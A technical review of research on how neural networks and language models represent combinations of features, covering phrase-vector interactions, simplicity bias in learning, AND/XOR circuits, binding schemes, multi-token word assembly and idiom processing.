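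| Verb and object | CBOW | 0.423 | 0.428 | 0.404 |

The correction raised the correlation by at most 0.014, which is weak evidence with so few phrase pairs. For adjectives with nouns, changing the weights of the two words helped more than adding an interaction between them. There was limited room for improvement because agreement between the human raters was only 0.52.

Three-way associations could still matter for meaning even though the gains are small, because the method has to estimate them from scarce counts and fit them all with one shared table. It also assumes that the correction varies smoothly with the two word vectors, which is reasonable for "national park" and "national forest" but less so for a name like "Air Canada", which refers to one particular company. Frandsen and Ge found that for some phrases, particularly infrequent ones, the corrected vectors were no better than plain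 sums or even worse. Infrequent phrases are also the ones that occur too rarely to have vectors of their own.

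## How networks learn and compute combinations

"Star" and "bucks" together can favour "latte" more strongly than the two words do separately. To use this, a network must learn a statistic involving three words and compute something other than a sum. Networks tend to learn such statistics later than simpler ones, but a single nonlinear step is enough for the computation.

### Simple statistics first

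The order of a statistic is the number of variables it involves, so an average has order one and a correlation between two variables has order two. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, studied the sequence in which networks learn statistics of different orders. They used simplified copies of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One copy consisted of random images that matched each class's averages and pairwise correlations but had no higher-order structure. Two more realistic copies came from image generators. The researchers trained the same network, from the same starting weights, on each copy and on the real photographs, and always tested it on real photographs. Training on the simplest copy gave the same accuracy as training on the real photographs for about the first 50 steps. The more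 realistic copies did so for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) had already reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier, then more complex functions. Refinetti and colleagues show that a network can use increasingly complex statistics of its data even when the function it computes can't become more complex. Their example is a single neuron, which always separates two classes with a flat boundary. At first, the boundary depends only on the difference between the class averages. It then rotates to account for the correlations within each class, and fourth-order statistics finally move it towards the best position.

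In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues reversed the experiment by training on real data and testing on altered data. They edited images from one class to have the averages and correlations of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the second class, compared with 10% for random guessing. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to these edits.

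They also tested Pythia language models on artificial text that reproduced either the frequencies of single tokens or those of adjacent pairs. Early in training, the loss reached a minimum on the single-token text first, then on the pair text. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000, which is consistent with the models beginning to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacked. In the larger models, the losses later fell again, probably because these models had learned to infer the statistics of an unusual text from its earlier tokens.

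Neither kind of artificial text isolates the three-word statistics that matter for phrases. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, came closer by generating text with interactions only up to a chosen order. Their models fill in a missing word. With interactions of order two, each visible word contributes separately to every candidate's score, so the scores are additive. Order three also allows contributions from pairs of visible words, so "star" and "bucks" together can favour "latte" by more than the sum of their separate effects.

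To control the order of interactions, Rende and colleagues built a transformer that squares its activations between layers and whose attention weights do not depend on the input. With n layers, it can represent interactions up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. They fitted versions with two, four and six layers to TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and used them to generate text with interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33. They then trained an ordinary transformer on the real stories and tested it on the generated text. Its loss on the order-3 text changed little after 10,000 training steps, and its loss on the order-9 text changed little after 30,000. Its loss on the order-33 text was still falling at 100,000 steps. A small GPT-style model showed the same pattern.

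The generated text is an imperfect control because Rende and colleagues produced it by repeatedly replacing words in real stories, and they could not exclude leftover correlations from the originals. Their experiment with artificial data avoids this problem because they chose the interactions themselves. When the data contained only four-way interactions, the loss of a three-layer model plateaued at the level of the best two-way approximation, then at that of the best three-way approximation, before the model learned the full pattern.

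The amount of data also limits what a network can learn, however long it trains. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) studied next-token prediction on text from artificial grammars. A finite training set gives reliable correlations only between tokens within a certain distance of each other, and this distance grows with the size of the set. Correlations over longer distances reveal deeper parts of the grammar. Similarly, a training set contains few examples of three particular words together, so a network may not learn a phrase's special meaning.

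Networks can also take different amounts of time to learn statistics of the same order. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, trained a transformer on an artificial language whose word categories were divided into subcategories and then into smaller groups. The main categories formed separate clusters in the embeddings by step 24,000, the subcategories by step 69,000 and the smallest groups by step 134,000. Word pairs are enough to learn all these distinctions, since one word determines which group the next one belongs to. The result therefore resembles the training of word embeddings, in which strong pairwise modes emerge before weak ones.

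### Geometry that appears and fades

An additive arrangement can become non-additive during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on inputs such as "768, dark red, small circle", for which the correct next token was "red circle". Two colours and four shapes gave eight possible answers, and each of the 800 examples began with a different number. Every input had exactly one correct answer, and the answers were separate tokens, with "red circle" no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

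Under these conditions, the theory of neural collapse predicts that a network's final-layer activations will form eight equally spaced points, one for each answer. Early in training, the activations for two answers were more similar if the answers shared a colour or a shape. The networks, especially the larger ones, later moved towards the predicted arrangement.

We can compare the two arrangements by calculating their interaction terms. In the ideal early arrangement, the similarity of two answers equals the number of attributes they share. Adding a colour vector to a shape vector produces exactly these similarities, so the interaction is zero. In the ideal final arrangement, the eight points vary equally in seven directions. Colour accounts for one direction and shape for three, which leaves three for the interaction, or 43% of the variance.

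The task does not require this interaction, because a network could add one point to the score of every answer with the right colour and one to every answer with the right shape. The correct answer would then score 2 and the others at most 1. Continued training on separate labels can therefore produce a non-additive part in an activation even when addition would be enough to answer correctly.

The early arrangement may come from pairwise statistics, since "dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four answers. Zhao and colleagues also found that similarities based on colour and shape could remain visible in earlier layers after weakening in the last one. A researcher who examined only the final layer at the end of training could miss them.

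### Why some products are hard to learn

Some combinations are hard to learn because no smaller part of them helps predict the target. Suppose x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the target is x₁x₂x₃. Knowing any two of them does not help predict the target, because the third is equally likely to make it +1 or −1. A network therefore has to find the combination of all three at once.

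The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ contains the same product but is easier to learn. The first bit alone predicts part of the target, the first two together predict more, and a network can learn the full product last. Abbe and colleagues called this kind of structure a "staircase".

A calculation for one neuron shows why the smaller products help. Suppose the neuron applies a nonlinear function to u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and the slope of that function is a + bu + ½cu². While the network's output is still small compared with the target, gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ at a rate proportional to the average of target × slope × xᵢ. Any term in which a bit appears an odd number of times averages to zero. The table gives the largest remaining terms when w₂ and w₃ are small.

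| Target | Growth of w₁ | Growth of w₂ | Growth of w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | c w₂w₃ | c w₁w₃ | c w₁w₂ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | a | b w₁ | c w₁(w₂ + w₃) |

If every weight starts at 0.01 and the target is the product alone, each weight initially grows at a rate of 0.0001c. With the staircase, w₁ starts growing at once because its rate does not depend on the other weights. When w₁ reaches 0.5, the rate for w₂ has risen from 0.01b to 0.5b. When w₂ has also reached 0.5, the rate for w₃ is about 0.26c, more than 2,000 times the initial rate for the product alone.

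Rende and colleagues derived a similar dependence for a two-layer version of their model in which each token is a single number. The second layer fits the pairwise statistics, and the first supplies the three-way interactions. A small weight in the first layer grows at a rate proportional to a weight in the second, so it hardly grows until the second layer has fitted some pairwise structure. Even then, it grows only if the pairwise fit leaves some three-way correlations unexplained. They did not estimate how long each stage takes.

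Whether a combination has useful smaller pieces depends on both the combination and the data. If each input is +1 when true and −1 when false, AND, which is true only if both inputs are true, equals ¼(1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂). This formula contains x₁ and x₂ as separate terms, so each input is evidence for the answer. A brand name that requires both "star" and "bucks" is an example. XOR, which is true if exactly one input is true, equals ½(1 − x₁x₂), which has no separate term for either input.

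When both inputs are usually false, each one alone predicts XOR. Suppose each input is true 10% of the time, independently of the other. XOR is then true 90% of the time when the first input is true, because the second is usually false, but only 10% of the time when the first is false. XOR may therefore be easy for a network to learn when the features are rare, even though it is hard when each is present half the time.

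### Computing AND and XOR

A single neuron can compute the AND of two inputs, with 0 for false and 1 for true, by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. Subtracting twice the neuron's output from the sum of the inputs gives XOR.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | AND = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2 × AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
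| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As in the "December" and "Christmas" example, the values are additive until the ReLU sets the negative value to zero, which here creates a surplus of 1. XOR needs no further nonlinear step, because a linear readout can compute it from the two inputs and their AND.

The subtracted constant has to suit the sizes of the inputs. The neuron in the table would output 0.5 for a single input of 1.5, as though both inputs were partly present. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that trained networks compute a softer version of AND, with a constant that fits the actual sizes of the inputs.

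### Many combinations in few neurons

A network with one neuron for every pair of inputs would need 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs and about 50 million for 10,000. If only a few inputs are active at a time, many pairs can share neurons.

In the scheme that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit describe, each AND has a code, a set of neurons that all compute it. Different codes overlap slightly. Suppose the code for "x₃ AND x₆" is neurons 1 to 4 and the code for "x₂ AND x₄" is neurons 4 to 7. Each neuron adds up the inputs of the codes it belongs to, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. If x₃ and x₆ are active, all four neurons in the first code output 1. If x₃ and x₂ are active instead, neither AND is true, but neuron 4 still outputs 1 because it receives both inputs. The average over each code is then 0.25, which a later threshold can remove.

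Researchers found codes like these in the weights of small networks trained on logical formulas. As the formulas grew longer, the networks became less accurate because they could no longer fit enough codes that overlapped only slightly. The evidence about the mechanism is fairly direct because the researchers could read the computation from the weights, but nearly all of it comes from networks with one hidden layer.

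In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) found a different solution in a toy model of the Universal-AND problem, where a network must compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The main version had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons followed by a linear readout. The network used every neuron for every pair instead of giving each pair a small code. Each neuron's weight for an input was either about 0.1 or about −0.25. The pattern of weights seemed random, and the positive value was roughly three times as common.

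For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Group A has positive weights for both inputs, B1 has a positive weight only for the first, B2 only for the second, and C for neither. If we ignore the other inputs and add a constant of 0.05 before the ReLU, the groups have the following values.

| Group | Neither input active | Only the first active | Only the second active | Both active |
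|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is AND. Other active inputs shift these values, but their effects partly cancel when the readout averages over many neurons. The same weights work for every pair, because any two inputs divide the neurons into four such groups. The network used this shared solution even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own.

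When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, the network often learned something simpler instead of this solution, particularly if it had no more neurons than inputs. In one such case, the output for a pair was roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, which is purely additive. The sparsity of the inputs can therefore determine whether a network computes combinations or only adds.

Newgas's model is simpler than a layer of a language model. Its inputs are separate numbers, whereas a real layer usually receives features that already overlap in superposition. The readout also has as many weights as it needs, so only the number of neurons is limited. Newgas cites an earlier theoretical result that computing ANDs takes many more neurons than storing features. For m features, the number grows roughly like √m × log m for computation, but can grow only about as fast as log m for storage.

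### Readable but unused

A linear probe may be able to read XOR from an activation even if the network never uses XOR. The neurons in Newgas's model learned to compute AND, but 6.67 × (B1 + B2 − 2C) gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four columns of the table, which are the values of XOR. Newgas notes that a suitable readout can produce any function of two true-or-false inputs from the same neurons.

Networks can represent combinations of their inputs without training. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, calculated how strongly very wide networks with random weights represent these combinations, and found that a single nonlinear layer was enough for the full combination to appear alongside the separate inputs. A probe for XOR can therefore succeed just because the network's neurons are nonlinear.

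This affects how to interpret probes of language models. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) cites a 2024 essay by Marks as evidence that language models represent XORs of features in practice. Even if they do, the XORs may play no part in the models' behaviour.

The size of a probe's readout weights gives some indication of whether later layers use the feature it reads. Suppose an activation contains x₁, x₂ and a weak trace of their combination, 0.05 × AND. A probe can read XOR by giving these three numbers weights of 1, 1 and −40, but an error of only 0.01 in the third number then changes the result by 0.4. A later layer would need similarly large weights to use XOR, which weight decay penalizes. The difference is much smaller in Newgas's model, where the readout weights for XOR are about twice as large overall as those for AND.

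The size of the readout weights is not enough to determine whether a network uses XOR, because later layers can amplify a weak signal. A more direct test is to remove the interaction term from the activation, while keeping the contributions of the separate inputs, and measure how the output changes.

### Which colour goes with which shape

If a network computes "red and square" for a whole scene, the result doesn't determine whether the square is red. Adding the vectors for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle" gives the same sum for a red square with a blue circle as for a blue square with a red circle. Representing which properties belong to the same object is called binding, and Wattenberg and Viégas describe several ways a network might do it.

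One way is to transform each object's vector with a different matrix before adding them:

r = A(red + square) + B(blue + circle)

If the objects exchange colours, the result changes by (A − B)(blue − red), which is generally not zero. The matrices act like labelled slots that share the same space. A linear readout can recover the contents of each slot if the transformed directions are nearly orthogonal. Attention heads do something similar when they transform information from another token and add it to the current token.

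Matrix binding is additive in the contents of the slots, so it needs no interaction term. But the result depends on the order of the objects. "Blue circle, red square" describes the same scene as "red square, blue circle" but puts each object in the other slot. The number of feature directions also doubles, since "red" has one direction in the first slot and another in the second.

Tensor binding, which Zhang and McCoy favour for sequences, multiplies every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's vector. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and let blue and circle both be (0, 1). In the following tables, the rows are colours and the columns are shapes.

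| Scene | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue square, red circle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The order of the objects does not matter, because the network adds their tables. Multiplying the sum by the vector for "square" gives the square's colour, which for the first scene is (1, 0), or red. Unlike matrix binding, this scheme is non-additive in colour and shape, because the surplus for the four colour-shape pairs is the product of (red − blue) and (square − circle), which is not zero.

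Tensor binding turns two vectors of 1,000 numbers into a table of a million, so practical versions compress the table, which introduces some error. Wattenberg and Viégas found only mixed evidence that real networks use such schemes. One study of CLIP, a model that links images and text, had largely negative results, while a different study found signs of tensor products in recurrent networks.

Transformers can also link colours to shapes without putting the whole scene into one vector. Each word has its own activation, and the activations for "red" and "square" can carry similar identification vectors, which differ from those for "blue" and "circle". A later layer can then match words by comparing these vectors. Only the similarity between the vectors matters, so they need not have any meaning of their own. Wattenberg and Viégas cite Feng and Steinhardt, who found this mechanism in language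 models. Because the link between colour and shape depends on comparing two activations, an interaction term measured in either activation alone could miss it.

### Combinations never seen in training

Learning a value for each combination does not help with combinations that were absent from the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out what kernel models do with these new combinations. Such models keep a fixed representation of the input and learn only a linear readout. The theory assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

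They prove that such a model adds up one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. With two components, the outputs are

- f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂) for a pair that occurred in training
- f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) for a new pair

The term f₁₂ lets the model learn any answer for a pair it saw in training, but it contributes nothing for a new pair. A kernel model could therefore learn a special value for "Starbucks" from examples, but would have to treat a new compound as the sum of its parts.

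This restriction makes some rules impossible to extend to new pairs. Suppose items belong to two groups, +1 and −1, and the model must classify whether two items are in the same group. The answer is the product of the two group values, which no sum can reproduce for all pairs. The model therefore cannot infer that A and C are in the same group from the fact that A and B are and B and C are. It can learn an ordering, because it can determine whether A is greater than B by subtracting B's value from A's.

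Models can also fail on tasks that addition can solve. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each symbol has a hidden number from −4 to 4, and the target is the sum of the two numbers. The training set contains every pair in which at least one number is 0. The model learns these pairs perfectly but underestimates the sums of new pairs, because it has stored part of each training answer in a term specific to that pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak.

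The leak occurs because gradient descent finds the readout with the smallest total squared weight, which usually spreads an answer over several terms. They prove that the prediction for a new pair equals the true sum multiplied by

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of symbols that occur with every other symbol in training. S measures how strongly the representation encodes single components, and ranges from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, the representation does not encode pairs, and m is 1. If p = 1 and S = 0.4, then m = 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. For the training pair 3 and 0, the model assigns 2 to the symbol for 3 and the remaining 1 to the pair. For the new pair 3 and 3, it therefore predicts 4 instead of 6. If p = 4 and S is still 0.4, m rises to 0.89.

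Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in convolutional networks that added handwritten digits, and in two other types of network that used categories of photographs instead of digits. All these networks could change their internal representations during training, which the theory does not allow for. As predicted, larger training sets reduced the error. Moving the two images further apart also reduced it, most clearly in the convolutional networks, where a greater distance made the representation less specific to pairs. The agreement with the theory is mainly qualitative, and Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models.

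The second failure, shortcut bias, occurs when an easier cue predicts most of the training answers. In another task, an input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. Each feature has six possible values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. A conjunction-wise additive model can solve the task by learning a value for each combination of context and feature.

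The hardest version leaves out every input in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. In context 1, where the first feature matters, 27 of the 36 feature pairs remain, and the correct answer is category 1 for 18 of them. In context 2, the correct answer is category 2 for 18 of the 27. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training examples right by using only the context, and memorise the rest. This shortcut fails on every input that was left out, because the correct answer for those inputs is always category 2 in context 1 and category 1 in context 2.

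Kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the new inputs, depending on how strongly their representations encoded pairs of components compared with single components and full combinations. All three types of deep network did worse than chance on this version of the task, but better than chance when the training set included more of the missing feature pairs, which made the context a less reliable guide.

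## Combination-specific parts of word, phrase and image representations

A single nonlinear layer can produce terms for combinations even without training, so an interaction in a trained network could come from the data or from the network's own computation. Houghton and colleagues separated these sources with an artificial language in which they set the size of every effect. They also measured the interaction for ordinary English words in six transformers.

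### Interactions from additive data

The artificial language has 60 word forms, and each occurs 24 times in each of four classes, always in a different context. The score of each of the 600 possible next tokens is a weighted sum of the effects of the form, the class, the particular combination of form and class, and the context. Houghton and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates them and divides the results by their total. They trained networks with one hidden layer to predict these probabilities. Over 37,800 runs, they varied the weights of the four effects, the width of the hidden layer, and whether that layer applied a ReLU or was linear.

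With the weight of the combination set to zero, the ReLU networks still formed a small interaction. In the widest networks, it made up a median of 0.56% of the variation between forms and classes. Its confidence interval excluded zero in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The linear networks couldn't form an interaction at any width, because their hidden layer only adds up contributions from the form, the class and the context.

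A softmax can turn additive scores into probabilities with an interaction, which could be seen as making the data non-additive. The table extends the earlier example by using its scores of 0, 2, 2 and 4 as the scores of token A. The only other possible token, B, always scores 0.

| | Neither | Form only | Class only | Both | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| P(A) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |
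| ln P(A) | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.457 |
| ln P(B) | −0.693 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −4.018 | −0.457 |
| ln P(A) − ln P(B) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The log probabilities also have an interaction, but it is the same for both tokens because it comes from the total that the softmax divides by. The combination of form and class therefore doesn't favour one next token over another, unlike the combination of "star" and "bucks", which favours "latte".

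The networks also end in a softmax, so a hidden layer with no interaction can produce the correct scores. In that sense the data are additive, and the interaction in the hidden layer comes from the ReLU. A table of counts would be less exactly additive, because counting averages the probabilities over contexts, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

An interaction in a network therefore doesn't prove that the data contain anything specific to the combination. The experiment doesn't show that architecture explains most of the interaction in a real language model, since 0.56% is small and a transformer has many nonlinear layers instead of one. Data and capacity also mattered. The measured interaction grew when Houghton and colleagues planted a stronger one in the data, and wider layers represented more of it. The decomposition was unstable in layers with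 only 8 units, where the share due to the form differed by 0.70 between two runs on the same language.

### Nouns, verbs, subjects and objects

For the transformers, Houghton and colleagues used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. Each word appeared at least ten times in each class in a collection of 41,095 sentences. Three of the models were Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. The other three, called BabyLM here, were trained for 20 passes over a corpus of 100 million words meant to resemble the language available to a child. The table gives the percentage breakdown of the variation between words and classes at the last layer. The paper's main text swaps the ranges for the class effect, so the table uses the figures from the appendix.

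| Model | Noun or verb: word | Class | Interaction | Subject or object: word | Class | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 83.2 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 90.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| BabyLM 350M | 81.0 | 6.4 | 12.6 | 89.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 84.3 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 89.4 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 68.8 | 7.7 | 23.5 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.6 | 9.5 | 24.8 | 83.8 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
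| Pythia 1.4B | 67.0 | 8.4 | 24.6 | 82.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |

The interaction is larger than the class effect for nouns and verbs in every model, while the two are closer in size for subjects and objects. The interaction is below 1% in the input embeddings, which are the same whether "walk" is a noun or a verb, and it grows through the layers as the models incorporate context.

For nouns and verbs, the interaction is about twice as large in Pythia as in the BabyLM models. Pythia's larger training set might explain this, but the two families also learned from different kinds of text. The percentages leave out variation between contexts, which accounts for 56% to 72% of the variation in individual activations. The interaction accounts for only 2% to 8% of the total variation when contexts are included.

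The interaction also shares directions with the other two components. The terms of a balanced decomposition are orthogonal when averaged over the table, as shown earlier, but two terms can still point the same way in the activation space. Suppose "walk" moves by +1.5 along some direction when it is a noun and by −1.5 when it is a verb, while "run" moves by +0.5 and −0.5 along the same direction. The class effect is then +1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. The interaction for "walk" is +0.5 as a noun and −0.5 as a verb, and the reverse for "run". The interaction lies entirely along the class direction because the words differ only in how strongly the class affects them.

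In the transformers, between 7% and 24% of the interaction lay in the space spanned by the word and class effects, 3.5 to 11.2 times as much as in a random space of the same size. The two effects hardly overlapped, with less than 1% of the word effect lying along the class direction, though this was still more than chance.

Most of the interaction therefore lies outside the directions of the separate effects. In the largest models, the probes that distinguish a word's two uses without the shared class direction were right 90% to 94% of the time for nouns and verbs, and 80% to 84% for subjects and objects. With shuffled labels, they were right about 50% of the time. Some of this accuracy could come from the preceding words, because the probes use individual activations, which also contain information about the context. For example, "the" often comes before a noun and "to" before a verb.

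In a separate control, Houghton and colleagues tested whether the context could also explain the interaction itself. They fitted a linear map that predicts the activation at one word from the activation at the word before it, using only words outside the study. They then applied the map to the words before "walk" and the other study words, and compared the predicted interaction with the real one. At the last layer, the prediction accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction. A nonlinear map predicted the activations better but changed this share by at most 3 percentage points. The rest of the interaction depends on the word itself, although it could still involve context if the models process the same context differently for different words.

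These measurements show that the interaction is present and that it reaches the output, since its share of the variation in the next-token scores is similar to its share at the last layer. They don't show that the models' predictions depend on it, because Houghton and colleagues did not test whether removing it makes predictions worse.

### Words split over several tokens

Nearly all of these words are single tokens. If a tokenizer splits a name into "star" and "bucks", the model first has to combine the parts, and a brand direction could either replace them or be added to them. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) found signs of replacement. The researchers trained linear probes on two Llama models to identify the current token and its neighbours from the activation at each position. At the last token of a name such as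 "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy for both the current and previous tokens fell sharply in the early layers. This did not happen at other tokens, including earlier ones in the same name. Words that span several tokens showed the same pattern.

The word "erasure" may be too strong, because the researchers trained the probes on ordinary text. If the model moved the information about "Star" to a different direction in names, the probes would fail even though the information was still there. The effect is also too irregular to identify names and words reliably. Feucht and colleagues used it to score sequences of tokens in 500 Wikipedia articles. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 sequences they recovered were names or multi-token words, but the method recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, which has a larger token vocabulary, only 5% of the recovered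 sequences were names or multi-token words.

The last token also gains information about the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took the activation at the last token of a word and inserted it into a prompt for Llama-2-7b to repeat the word. The model wrote the whole word 64% of the time when the activation came from the best layers, between the fifth and the seventh. For 22.6% of words, no layer worked. The model may lack a combined representation for some words, or the prompt may fail to extract it.

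Kaplan and colleagues also found evidence that the model uses these representations. They took country names that are normally single tokens, split each in two, and asked Llama-2-7b for the capitals. It answered 88% correctly. They then removed the outputs of some of the feedforward layers, which contain the model's nonlinear neurons and process each token separately. Accuracy dropped to 41% when they removed the outputs of the few layers in which they could detect the whole name, compared with 74% when they chose the same number of layers at random.

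Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a combined representation is more useful in practice than an average of its parts. They added multi-token words to Llama-2-7b's vocabulary as single tokens, giving each a vector derived from the activation at its last token. In another version, they averaged the vectors of the word's tokens. In both versions, they gave a shared linear map the same short extra training and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table shows how often each version predicted the next token correctly.

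| Text | Original vocabulary | Combined representation | Average of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

The average lacks information that the model's own processing supplies, especially in Arabic. However, averaging is a weak version of additive composition because it weights all tokens equally and ignores their order.

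### How the parts combine

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the assembly step in more detail. They also split single-token words in two to compare the result with the model's normal representation of the same word. In Llama-2-7b, "po" + "or" produces an activation close to that of "poor", with a cosine similarity of 0.91 near the last layer, while "err" + "or" reaches only 0.48 with "error". Poor matches also affect the model's predictions. Its top next-token prediction was the same as for the unsplit word in 78% of the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, compared with 24% of the lowest fifth.

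To find the cause, Busigin and Pinter copied single components of a successful run into a failed one. When two words share their second token, as "poor" and "error" do, the difference between them can reach the second position only through attention. For such pairs, copying the output of attention in Layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap between the two runs. For pairs that share their first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", it closed only 1%, while copying the output of the feedforward part of the same layer closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the first token to the second, and the feedforward part combines the two.

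Attention carries less information between ordinary neighbouring words than between the tokens of a split word. When Busigin and Pinter compared "the cat" with "a cat", copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, while the same measure gave 50.8% for split words. They found the same pattern in all twelve models they tested. Words with more tokens needed slightly more layers. In Llama-2-7b, the activation at the last token had closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token words and by Layer 6 for six-token words. The tokens in between helped pass the information along.

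Kaplan and colleagues describe the feedforward step as retrieving a word from an inner lexicon, while Busigin and Pinter argue that it is a continuous calculation. Their evidence is that multiplying the step's output by a factor between 0 and 1 raised the similarity smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95.

This test does not separate the two accounts well. Even if the layer retrieved a stored vector for each word, multiplying that vector by 0.5 would add half of it to the activation, and the similarity could still change smoothly. Gradually changing the layer's input would be more informative, because a discrete lookup should then switch abruptly from one word to another. Kaplan and colleagues also describe their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to.

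Neither study calculates an interaction term. One could calculate it by arranging first and second tokens in a table, although many of the combinations would not be words. The results of Busigin and Pinter apply only to words that have their own token. Rare words and names may work differently, because they never appear as single tokens during training.

### Predicting a phrase from its words

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, found that an affine map could predict a language model's representation of a phrase from the representations of its parts with some accuracy. An affine map transforms each part linearly and adds the results to a constant, so its predictions are additive. The map's errors largely failed to match people's judgements of which phrases have meanings that do not follow from their words, although one would expect larger errors for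 those phrases.

Liu and Neubig take this as a sign that the models may not distinguish the two kinds of phrase accurately. The size of the error may instead measure something other than whether a phrase is an idiom. Houghton and colleagues found interactions for ordinary nouns and verbs, so a phrase with a regular meaning could also have a large interaction. In that case, a large error would not identify an idiom even in a model that represented the meanings of idioms perfectly.

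Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether adding concept vectors can predict the sentence vectors of new combinations of concepts. They used 2,458 dialogue sentences, each labelled with the concepts it mentions, such as a location or a film genre. The sentences contained 90 combinations of 47 concepts, and the researchers averaged the sentence vectors for each combination. To predict each average, they fitted one vector per concept to the other 89 averages, then added up the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination.

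Additive structure became stronger during training and also from layer to layer, before declining in the top layers. Houghton and colleagues found that the interaction grows with depth too. The results are compatible because, in their models, the class effect and the interaction both take up a larger share in later layers, while the share of the word itself shrinks.

Guo and colleagues compared their predictions with those from shuffled labels. Beating this baseline shows that the concepts contribute something additive, but there could still be a large remainder. Averaging all the sentences with the same concepts also removes much of what is specific to each sentence, such as the film or town it mentions.

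### Idioms

Idioms are a clearer test because their figurative and literal meanings predict different continuations. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh et al. (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation like "old" suggests that the model read the idiom as "die", while "angry" suggests that it read the phrase literally. For each of 245 idioms, they chose 20 continuations for each meaning and added up their probabilities.

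They then replaced each component's output at the idiom's tokens, one component at a time, with its average over all the idiom sentences. Replacing the attention output in Layer 1 lowered the probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. Replacing the feedforward outputs in the first few layers had a similar effect, but after about the fourth layer neither kind of replacement mattered. Replacements in Layer 1 had less effect on sentences that used "die" or "kick the container" instead of the idiom, so the effect on the idiom was not just a general loss of meaning.

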